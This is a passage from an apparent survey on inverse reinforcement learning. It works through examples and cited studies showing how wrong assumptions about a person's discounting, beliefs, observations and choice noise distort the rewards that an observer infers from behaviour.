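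With k = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from the start, so it is the best plan. But once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

- A resolute planner keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. She buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive planner follows whatever plan looks best at each moment and doesn't foresee that she will abandon it. She buys the membership and goes home.
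- A sophisticated planner knows what she will want later and takes it into account. She expects to skip the exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership.

Under exponential discounting, all three planners would act the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of plan exist in any environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. They need this condition because hyperbolic discount weights add up to infinity over infinite time. A resolute planner may have to act differently in the same state depending on when she reaches it.

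### What the three planners reveal

The noisy version of each planner applies the Boltzmann formula to the values she computes. In the table below, β is 1 and going home is always worth 0. The fourth column gives alternative rewards for buying, exercising and the time afterwards that produce exactly the same behavior as −1, −16 and 30.

| Planner | Buys | Exercises once a member | Other rewards with the same behavior | Best plan for those at γ = 0.9 |
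|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% | −1, 24, −30 | go home at once |
| Naive | 73% | 27% | 1, −1, 0 | buy, then go home |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1, −1, 0 | go home at once |

With the original rewards, the best plan under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9. That plan is not the best one under any of the alternative rewards. The naive planner, for instance, could be someone who would benefit greatly from exercise but keeps putting it off, or someone who likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gains nothing from it. An assistant should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but their behavior at the gym is identical.

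The behavior of a naive or sophisticated planner reveals only how much the actions in each state differ in value, as that planner calculates it. Skalse and Abate found no equally exact description for the resolute planner, whose behavior can depend on time. They prove that, for all three planners, behavior generally cannot determine the optimal policy under exponential discounting. In any environment that ends and in which actions affect what happens next, for every reward there is another that leads to the same behavior but has different optimal policies.

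The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 1/2 for Ines. Even then, the result fails only in some environments. In others the ambiguity remains, because Ines gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3, while an exponential planner with γ = 0.5 gives it 1/4.

Ines has no single standard of her own, since she wants to exercise when she is at home but not when she is at the gym. This is a problem for the objection that exponential discounting is the wrong standard for someone who doesn't discount that way. An assistant that copies her naive planning avoids the ambiguity about what she wants, but it will buy memberships that she doesn't use.

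### Mistaking a hyperbolic planner for a consistent one

These results about ambiguity hold even if the observer knows exactly how Ines discounts and which type of planner she is. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case of an observer who assumes the wrong discount function.

The earlier framework gives part of the answer. In it, no model is robust to a person who would act the same way under two rewards that are not equivalent. If rewards count as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies under exponential discounting, hyperbolic planners generally do act the same way under some non-equivalent rewards, so no assumed model can guarantee that the inferred reward will be good. It is still unknown how large the error usually is and whether a different standard would give better results.

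In the gym example, the error is large. Suppose the observer assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality and sees a naive Ines buy the membership 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. The observer concludes that exercise is not worth the effort to her, even counting the benefits. That leaves no reason to buy a membership, so the observer infers that buying one is worth 1 in itself. The observer reaches both conclusions whatever γ it assumes.

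### Inferring the inconsistency along with the preferences

Evans and colleagues treat how a person discounts as another unknown. In their simulations, people walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Each place has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a donut store can be tempting up close. Alice, a naive planner, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar tastes, takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the temptation.

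The program initially treats many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise, strength of discounting and planner type as equally likely, within fixed limits, and then calculates how probable each combination is given the observed walk. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts enough to head for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her walk has a further explanation, because she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

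In another test, the same person ends up at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points. Both figures are close to an even split, though Evans and colleagues take the result as support for their model. The program also gives the cafe a higher probability if its prior makes high noise less likely.

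In a larger test with clearer results, Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. People without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, and the program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency. One or two walks are thus too little evidence for either people or the program to tell an inconsistent person from a misinformed one.

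Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because people may misread each other in the same way. Evans and colleagues list a different standard and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

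## Errors about the environment and the person's beliefs about it

An observer who infers from Ines's commute how much she values breakfast has to know how often the bus is late and how often she thinks it is late. The inference can go wrong if the observer is wrong about the dynamics, if Ines has false beliefs about them, or if she sees something each morning that is missing from the data.

In each row below, breakfast is really worth 10, the bus is late 20% of the time, and the observer solves the same equation as before.

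| What is wrong | Ines cycles on | Inferred value of breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% of mornings | 10 |
| The observer thinks the bus is late 10% of the time | 73% | 20 |
| Ines thinks the bus is never late | 31% | 0 |
| Ines checks a live departure board that the data omit | 45% | 3.3 |

In the last row, Ines usually takes the bus when the board shows it on time and almost always cycles when the board shows it late. The observer sees only the mix of bus and bicycle trips, not what the board showed. At a value of 3.3, breakfast does not justify the effort of cycling the hill, so an assistant that can't see the board recommends the bus every day, although the bicycle is the better choice without that information.

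### Any error in the probabilities removes the guarantee

Suppose Ines can take a boat trip on Sunday or stay at home, which is worth 0. The water is equally likely to be rough or calm. If she doesn't mind rough water, the trip might be worth 1 to her either way. If she does mind, it might be worth −9 on rough water and 11 on calm water. Both rewards average 1, so they lead to the same behavior. But if the chance of rough water is 60%, the first reward still averages 1, while the second averages 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × 11 = −1. Ines should then take the trip if she has the first reward and stay at home if she has the second.

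At 50/50, the two rewards differ only by an outcome redistribution, but at 60/40 the same difference changes the expected reward. Skalse and Abate prove a result for all behavioral models whose predictions stay the same under outcome redistribution. If the person acts on one set of dynamics and the observer assumes another, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies. Nor can any bound below 0.5 be guaranteed on its STARC distance from the true reward, whichever dynamics one uses to compare the two. This is true even if the person's dynamics and the observer's differ by an arbitrarily small amount in a single state. The theorem covers the three standard models and any other model in which behavior depends on the reward only through the long-run values of actions.

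This applies to the first two kinds of error. Suppose the real odds are 60/40 and Ines knows this, but the observer assumes 50/50. If every trip is worth 1 to her, the observer may instead infer that a trip is worth −9 with one outcome and 11 with the other, which average to 1 at the assumed odds. As with an error in the discount factor, the wrong reward does harm only if someone later corrects the odds without inferring the reward again.

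The problem is harder to avoid if Ines is the one who wrongly believes the odds are 50/50. She takes the trip equally often under both rewards, but at the real odds the trip is a mistake under one of them. Even an observer who knows exactly what she believes cannot tell which reward she has.

A small error matters only if the outcomes differ a lot in reward. With two outcomes, the average reward changes by the error in the probability times the difference between the rewards, here 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the real chance of rough water were 50.1%, the same reversal would need a difference of 2,000, for example between −999 and 1,001. If all rewards were between −10 and 10, an error of one percentage point would change the average for one step by at most 0.2. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so no error is small enough to rule out a reversal. As with the discount factor, Skalse and Abate suggest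 that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the result. Hong and colleagues' bound for wrong beliefs relies on such restrictions.

### Using the reward in a new environment

This kind of ambiguity causes trouble even when the observer's model of the person is exactly right, if someone then uses the reward under different dynamics. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that wraps around at the edges. The floor is slippery, so a step to the right takes the walker straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. The following two rewards, which depend only on where the walker actually moves, fit their description.

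| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left, and 0 for up or down. On a dry floor, where nobody moves diagonally, the first favors going right and the second favors going left. Skalse and Abate prove that, similarly, for any two different dynamics and any true reward, some pairs of rewards that fit the behavior under one dynamics are arbitrarily close to being opposites under the other.

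Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, not on the outcome, would exclude such rewards, which look contrived, but Ines's commute shows that some ambiguity would remain. The Ines who gets 10 from breakfast commutes exactly like one who doesn't care about breakfast but gets 8.2 from cycling and 7.2 from the bus ride. If the bus company then eliminates all delays, the bus is worth 9 to the first Ines, who should switch to it, while the second should keep cycling. This ambiguity comes from potential shaping. The average reward that shaping adds to an action depends on where the action leads, so it cancels only under the original dynamics.

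Knowing a person's reward would not be enough to predict what they will do in a new environment, because their actions also depend on their beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease can both fit everything the system has seen but favor different treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's preference for the second treatment over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

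Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when past behavior rules out a decision after such a change. Experience in more environments narrows the range of decisions that remain possible. If the system's only information is that something about a variable will change, past behavior does not rule out any decision.

### Learning what the person believes

An observer could try to infer Ines's beliefs along with her reward. Her log-odds of cycling are −0.8 + 0.9qx, where q is the probability she assigns to a late bus and x is the value she places on breakfast. From her commute alone, the observer can estimate the product qx but not q and x separately. Ines would cycle just as often if she expected delays on 20% of mornings and valued breakfast at 10 as she would if she expected them on 10% and valued it at 20.

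In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) separate people's beliefs from their rewards by first watching them perform tasks with known rewards. Suppose that instead of breakfast, Ines gets a bonus for arriving early that the observer knows is worth 10 to her. If she cycles on 31% of mornings, her log-odds are −0.8, so q, the probability she assigns to the bus being late, must be 0. The observer can then use this belief to interpret her other choices.

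For larger problems, their algorithm searches for the beliefs about the dynamics under which the observed actions are most probable, assuming that the person follows the maximal causal entropy model. With only one task, the algorithm could explain almost any behavior by supposing that the person expects every action to lead to the best possible state. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or restrict the beliefs so that the person can only confuse the effects of one action with those of others.

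In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong reward from demonstrators with false beliefs, but inferred an accurate one when it used a learned model of those beliefs. In another experiment, 12 people played the Lunar Lander game, and a learned model of their beliefs explained their actions better than the real physics did. An assistant could then infer where a player was trying to go and choose the action that would get there under the real physics.

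The method requires known rewards for the first tasks, known real dynamics, and a person whose beliefs stay the same from task to task. Reddy and colleagues write that it could in principle work without known rewards, but that the beliefs usually then become too difficult to learn. Correcting for a false belief also cannot add information that is missing from the behavior. An observer who knows that Ines trusts the bus completely still cannot tell from her commute how much she values breakfast.

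### Limiting the loss instead of finding the reward

If the goal is only to perform well, the learner may not need the right reward. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's, such as a self-driving car that learns from a car with different handling. The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did.

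They assume that the reward depends only on the state. A policy with the same visit frequencies then collects exactly as much reward as the demonstrator. Compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, the learner loses only the difference between what experts can achieve in the two environments. This gives the bound

loss ≤ γ · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and Δ is the largest total difference in outcome probabilities for any action. The bound does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because it concerns the performance of one policy in one environment and says nothing about how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

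Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, but it is useful only when the mismatch Δ is small. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −10 and 10, the bound is 900Δ. The expected returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200, so the bound gives no information once Δ reaches about 0.22.

The learner may also be unable to match the demonstrator's visit frequencies. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether it can, but the test checks only whether a system of linear equations has a solution, and the solution may include negative probabilities. For example, if the demonstrator is never late and the learner can choose only between buses that are late 20% and 50% of the time, every mixture of the two is sometimes late. The equations have a solution anyway, in which the learner takes the first bus with probability 5/3 and the second with probability −2/3.

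To handle larger mismatches, they propose a robust version of the algorithm in which the learner plays against an imagined opponent who changes the dynamics within set limits. It performed more stably than the standard algorithm in both finite and continuous environments. The user has to choose the limits in advance. The method also assumes that reward depends only on the state, which excludes people who care how they get somewhere, such as Ines if she enjoys cycling.

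### Watching the same person in several environments

A change in the dynamics can also help the observer. Suppose the bus company eliminates delays and Ines knows about it. If she values breakfast at 10, her log-odds of cycling fall from 1 to −0.8. Her feelings about the two rides haven't changed, so the fall of 1.8 must equal 0.9 × 0.2 × x, where x is the value she places on breakfast. This gives x = 10. If she cared only about the rides, her log-odds would have stayed at 1.

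*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that combining environments in this way reduces the ambiguity of the reward when the demonstrator follows the maximal causal entropy model. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) extended this work. If the observer knows the demonstrator's policies exactly, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

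Cao and colleagues assume that the reward does not depend on the outcome of an action. If it does, the observer may need more environments. For a boat trip with two possible outcomes, two environments with different odds are enough to determine the rewards, since they give two equations with two unknowns. With three outcomes, the observer would need three environments.

Demonstrations are often expensive, so it matters which environments the observer chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing them. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter the demonstrator's behavior there. The method measures this with a matrix H_P, the second derivatives of the best achievable value in environment P with respect to the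 weights. If H is the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far, the information still to be gained from P is the largest eigenvalue of

H^(−1/2) · H_P · H^(−1/2).

The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment where it has the most to gain. After the first phase, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and the rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, the bound on the loss has an additional term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce this term.

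The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had 10 environments with very unequal differences between them and received 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss in 1,000 new environments.

| How the learner chose environments | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Most informative, without a first phase | 0.126 |
| Most informative, after cycling through all of them | 0.136 |
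| Each in turn | 0.196 |
| Always the same one | 0.244 |

Choosing among 10 environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information about the reward. In a test with 100 mazes, active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

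The demonstrators in these tests were simulated and knew the dynamics of every environment. The theory also assumes a known noise level, though an extension allows for a wrong one, with additional error. People are more likely to hold false beliefs about an environment when it changes often. If Ines hasn't noticed that the buses now run on time, she still cycles on 73% of mornings. The observer then concludes that breakfast is worth nothing to her and that she prefers the bicycle ride to the bus ride by 1.

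### When the records leave something out

Medical records are a common source of data for inverse reinforcement learning, and they rarely contain everything the doctor knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer a reward under which B is better for everyone and the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. An assistant that optimized this reward would give the patients with low blood pressure the wrong treatment.

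Their method estimates how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' choices look optimal. It first infers one reward for all patients from the recorded data and holds that reward fixed. It then adds a separate correction to the reward for each patient's record, keeping the corrections as small as it can while matching the doctors' actions. Each correction adjusts the rewards of actions around a limited number of points in the space of recorded measurements. The estimate is the average size of the corrections.

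Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated chemotherapy decisions, and real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. They hid different amounts of information from the learner.

| Data and what the learner could see | Actions matched without corrections | Actions matched with corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
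| Navigation, one hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, three features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
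| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For navigation, the percentages count only actions near the turns. The corrections are larger when more relevant information is missing. A second hidden fact roughly doubles their size, but a second turn that depends on the same fact does not. In the intensive-care data, adding features that hardly predict treatment leaves the size of the corrections almost unchanged.

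The better match with the doctors' actions is weaker evidence. In the intensive-care test, each patient's correction has up to 120 parameters, which the method fits to the same actions it is then tested on. The 89.4% match therefore doesn't show how well the method would predict a new patient's treatment.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that the doctors are nearly optimal. If two doctors treat identical patients differently because one of them is wrong, the method counts the difference as missing information. Benac and colleagues accept this because they want to know how much information would have to be missing if the doctors were right. A large estimate is a reason to distrust the inferred reward or collect better data, but it doesn't identify the missing information, and the method doesn't change the shared reward inferred by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

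## Errors in the level and form of noise in human choices

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality must choose a value for β, often with little evidence. As shown earlier, a value that is wrong by the same factor everywhere only rescales the inferred reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake acts like a careless player with a lot at stake.

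Some conclusions don't depend on the scale of the inferred values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inferred values from the actions of AI agents under several assumed settings of β. The scale of these values changed with β, but the gap between the agents' beliefs and actions still narrowed after the agents reasoned.

Many researchers therefore fix β in advance. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this convention but warns that a wrong value may harm both the inferred reward and the policies based on it.

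### When β differs between choices or people

An observer who assumes the same β for every choice can identify every best action and still misjudge which choice matters more. Suppose Ines chooses carefully between two bicycle lamps (a β of 10 and a difference in worth of 0.2) and hurriedly between two sandwiches (a β of 1 and a difference of 1). Her log-odds of picking the better option are β times the difference in worth, which is 2 for the lamps and 1 for the sandwiches. An assistant that assumes one β would conclude that the lamp choice matters more, so if it had time to help with only one choice, it would help with the lamps, where at most 0.2 is at stake.

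*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. This makes the model more flexible, but the observer then needs outside information about how careful the person was in each state. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gets this information from the robot's questions. After the robot asks a person to pay attention to certain features of a task, it assumes a high β for those features and a low β for the rest.

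Pooling data from several people causes a similar problem. Suppose two colleagues both value coffee at 3, tea at 2 and juice at 1, but one has a β of 3 and the other 0.3. If they choose equally often, together they take coffee 69% of the time, tea 19% and juice 12%. An observer who assumes a single β of 1 infers that coffee beats tea by 1.3 and tea beats juice by 0.4, although the true differences are equal. No single β would make the inferred differences equal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard method that avoids this by giving each demonstrator a separate β before fitting one shared reward. The method still requires information about how the demonstrators' noise levels compare.

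### When something else fixes the scale

A wrong β can also distort the inferred reward when the observer already knows part of it. On Ines's commute, the observer knows that the hill carries a penalty of 0.8. Her log-odds of cycling are β(−0.8 + 0.18x), where x is the value of breakfast, and they equal 1. With the correct β of 1, x is 10. An observer who assumes a β of 2 gets 7.2, because the hill's penalty is fixed and can't shrink with the rest of the reward.

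This observer still recommends the bicycle on the usual route. But if roadworks force Ines onto a steeper hill, which she values at −1.5, cycling is still better for her by −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3, while the observer calculates −1.5 + 1.3 = −0.2 and recommends the bus.

The scale also matters if the planner that uses the reward is noisy itself. A planner that always takes the best action ignores the scale, but one that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus becomes more random when the reward is too small and less random when it is too large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the resulting loss. If the demonstrator's noise level is β_E and the learner assumes β, the learner infers β_E/β times the true reward. The loss is then at most

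(β_E/β − 1)² · θᵀ H_P θ,

where θ is the vector of true reward weights and H_P is the matrix of second derivatives used earlier to choose environments. For a set of environments, the bound takes the largest value of the second factor. The loss thus grows with the square of the mismatch, provided the rescaled reward stays close to the true one.

For a single choice between coffee and tea, with coffee worth 1 more and an assumed β of 1, the second factor is 0.197.

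| Demonstrator's β | Planner takes coffee | Actual loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.067 | 0.197 |

More demonstrations don't reduce this loss. However, the loss includes the entropy bonus, so someone who cares only about the drinks would prefer the planner in the last row to the one with the correct scale.

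### Why guessing low is usually safer

Limiting the possible rewards also fixes their scale, and overestimating β can then be much worse than underestimating it. Suppose coffee is worth 1 more than tea to Ines and her β is 1. The observer assumes that either coffee is worth 1 more or tea is worth 0.1 more, and initially treats the two as equally likely. Over five afternoons, Ines takes coffee four times and tea once.

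| Assumed β | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | coffee is better, with odds of 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | coffee is better, with odds of 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 | tea is better, with odds of 84 to 1 |

With a β of 10, someone who prefers coffee by 1 would almost never take tea, so a single cup of tea outweighs four cups of coffee as evidence. The observer learns little with a β of 0.1, but still favors the correct preference.

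*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) also found, in simulated grids, that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. The observer chose among 1,000 candidate rewards after five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot. It used either a default β of 1 or a value fitted to feedback on rewards it already knew. When people's choices were very noisy, the default was too high and led to clearly worse policies, while the fitted value did about as well as the true one.

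They explain this with three propositions. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. A high β also makes the observer more confident, whether or not the observer is right. And if the person never makes mistakes, they argue, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes, so a low value does little harm.

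The last claim is not quite correct, because its proof omits the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If Ines always takes coffee, an observer who assumes a β of 1 finds a reward difference of 5 more likely than the true difference of 1. In a choice between two drinks, this overestimate affects only the scale of the inferred rewards.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it, in tests with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The effect of a wrong β depended on both the size of the error and the amount of data.

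Underestimating β is less safe when the observer also chooses which feedback to request. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' tests, the simulated people had a β of 0.1 in demonstrations, 1 in stopping decisions and 10 in comparisons. An observer that assumed a β of 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and made worse choices about what to request.

The most informative type of feedback also depends on β. Demonstrations reveal more when people are careful, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths. Most of these paths are uninformative when people are careless, so a comparison between two well-chosen paths reveals more.

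Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people. They found demonstrations difficult because the controls were slippery, but found comparisons easy. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The improvement was largest when the observer chose which feedback to request. But to fit β, the researchers had to ask people to pursue rewards that weren't their own, and people may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

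### When the noise has another form

Boltzmann rationality is only one model of noisy choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a person picks the option with the highest value after a random disturbance is added to each option's value. The Gumbel disturbances described earlier produce the Boltzmann formula, but other distributions produce different choice probabilities.

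For example, suppose a person's choice between two drinks depends on the difference in value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.7. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with a β of 1 infers a difference of 0.95 when the true difference is 1, and 8.5 when it is 6. The observer always identifies the preferred drink but overestimates strong preferences.

Biases can harm reward inference more than noise whose distribution differs from the one assumed. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight departures from rational planning, each by changing one part of the Bellman equation for long-run value.

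| Departure | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | usually, but not always, takes the better action |
| Illusion of control | misjudges how predictable outcomes are |
| Optimism or pessimism | expects good outcomes too often or too rarely |
| Prospect bias | feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and may weigh losses more heavily |
| Extremal bias | cares about the best moment instead of the total |
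| Myopic discounting | uses too low a discount factor |
| Short horizon | plans only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

The observer was first given the correct model of the person, including the strength of the bias. The tests used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better.

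With enough data, every departure from rationality except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. With 30-step demonstrations, the observer learned the most from a strongly optimistic person. The second best was a setting of the illusion of control that actually reverses the illusion, so that the person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely.

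Biased people can reveal more about their rewards than rational people do, because their behavior may vary more with those rewards. If coffee is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than tea, a rational person always takes coffee. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95% of the time, so an observer can infer the difference from the rate. In a grid with a dangerous hole, a rational walker took the long way round to a large reward whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 0 or 1. A walker who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth more than 0.

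Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The observer had to infer which of four possible weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed. They also ran a second algorithm that searches for the single best-fitting reward, and measured the return of the best path under that reward. The best possible return is 1, and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0.

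| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Return with the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.856 |

An observer who ignored the driving and gave each of the four weights a probability of 1/4 would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. The driver with the longest horizon therefore revealed almost nothing about its weight, because all four weights led to similar behavior. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

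The results reversed when the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10 for everyone. Inference could then be worse than ignoring the behavior, and the harm from the wrong model was far greater than the differences between the biases under correct models. In the coffee example, an observer that assumed a β of 10 gave the true reward a probability of about 1%, for a log loss of 4.4. Ignoring all five afternoons would have given a log loss of 0.69.

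A roughly correct model often avoided most of the harm. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who confused a short horizon with a low discount factor also did better. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one is harder, since it requires a precise model of the bias. All these demonstrators were simulated, so it remains unknown how closely a model would have to match a real person.

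Some of the harm probably came from overconfidence, since a β of 10 implies that people rarely make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases and fitted β while keeping the Boltzmann model. Compared with using a β of 1, fitting β reduced the loss for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. Even with a fitted β, the observer often did much worse than one who knew the bias.

With extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), the fitted model predicted behavior almost perfectly but still did worse. Nearly all candidate rewards fitted the behavior equally well, so the good fit did not help identify the right one.

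### Options that resemble each other

The Boltzmann formula treats every option as separate, even if two are nearly the same. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If the right side instead has three almost identical paths, the model gives each of the four paths 25%, which halves the predicted probability of going left.

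Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this prediction online with 80 people, excluding three who failed an attention check. Those who saw one good path on each side chose the left 47.5% of the time. Another group saw two more paths on the right and chose the left 41% of the time. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that the second group would choose the left only 23% of the time.

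An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model would therefore misread the second group. The left path had a share of 41% and the three right-hand paths averaged 19.7% each, so with a β of 1 the left path appears to be worth log(41/19.7), or 0.73, more than each of them. In the first group, it appears to be worth 0.1 less than the right path. Adding near-copies of one option makes the other look much more attractive to this observer than it is.

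Their alternative model, LESS, divides each path's exponential term by the number of similar paths, or more exactly by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / density(path).

This predicts 47.5% for the left in both groups, which is closer to 41% but still too high. People in the second group also favored one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model explains.

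Because of this crowding, the Boltzmann observer learns too little from a path that has many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model, inference was best when the observer's model matched the one that generated the paths.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm. The observer couldn't consider every possible movement, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of movements. In two of three tasks, LESS gave more consistent results from a single demonstration. In the task they analyze in most detail, however, this advantage disappeared with samples of 300 or more movements. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They couldn't tell which model was more accurate because they didn't know what the participants wanted.

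### Mistakes that repeat

Boltzmann noise is independent from one choice to the next, so once the reward is known, past choices don't help predict future ones. But people tend to repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If an observer knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high probability on the fifth day.

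An observer who treats repeated choices as independent can become far too confident about an unknown reward. Suppose Ines picks one of two routes on her first day and sticks to it out of habit. Her route is worth 1 less than the other, and with a β of 1 she would make this mistake 27% of the time. An observer who allows for habit counts 20 identical trips as a single choice, which favors the wrong conclusion, that her route is better, by odds of 2.7 to 1. If the observer counts them as 20 independent choices, the odds rise to e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1.

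Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward. Policies that earn more are more likely, but once the observer has seen part of a policy, it can predict the rest. This includes consistent mistakes. Because there are far too many policies to list, they train a neural network to generate them and then narrow down the possibilities as the person acts.

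They tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes, and its best version predicted almost as well as a model trained on many other people's games.

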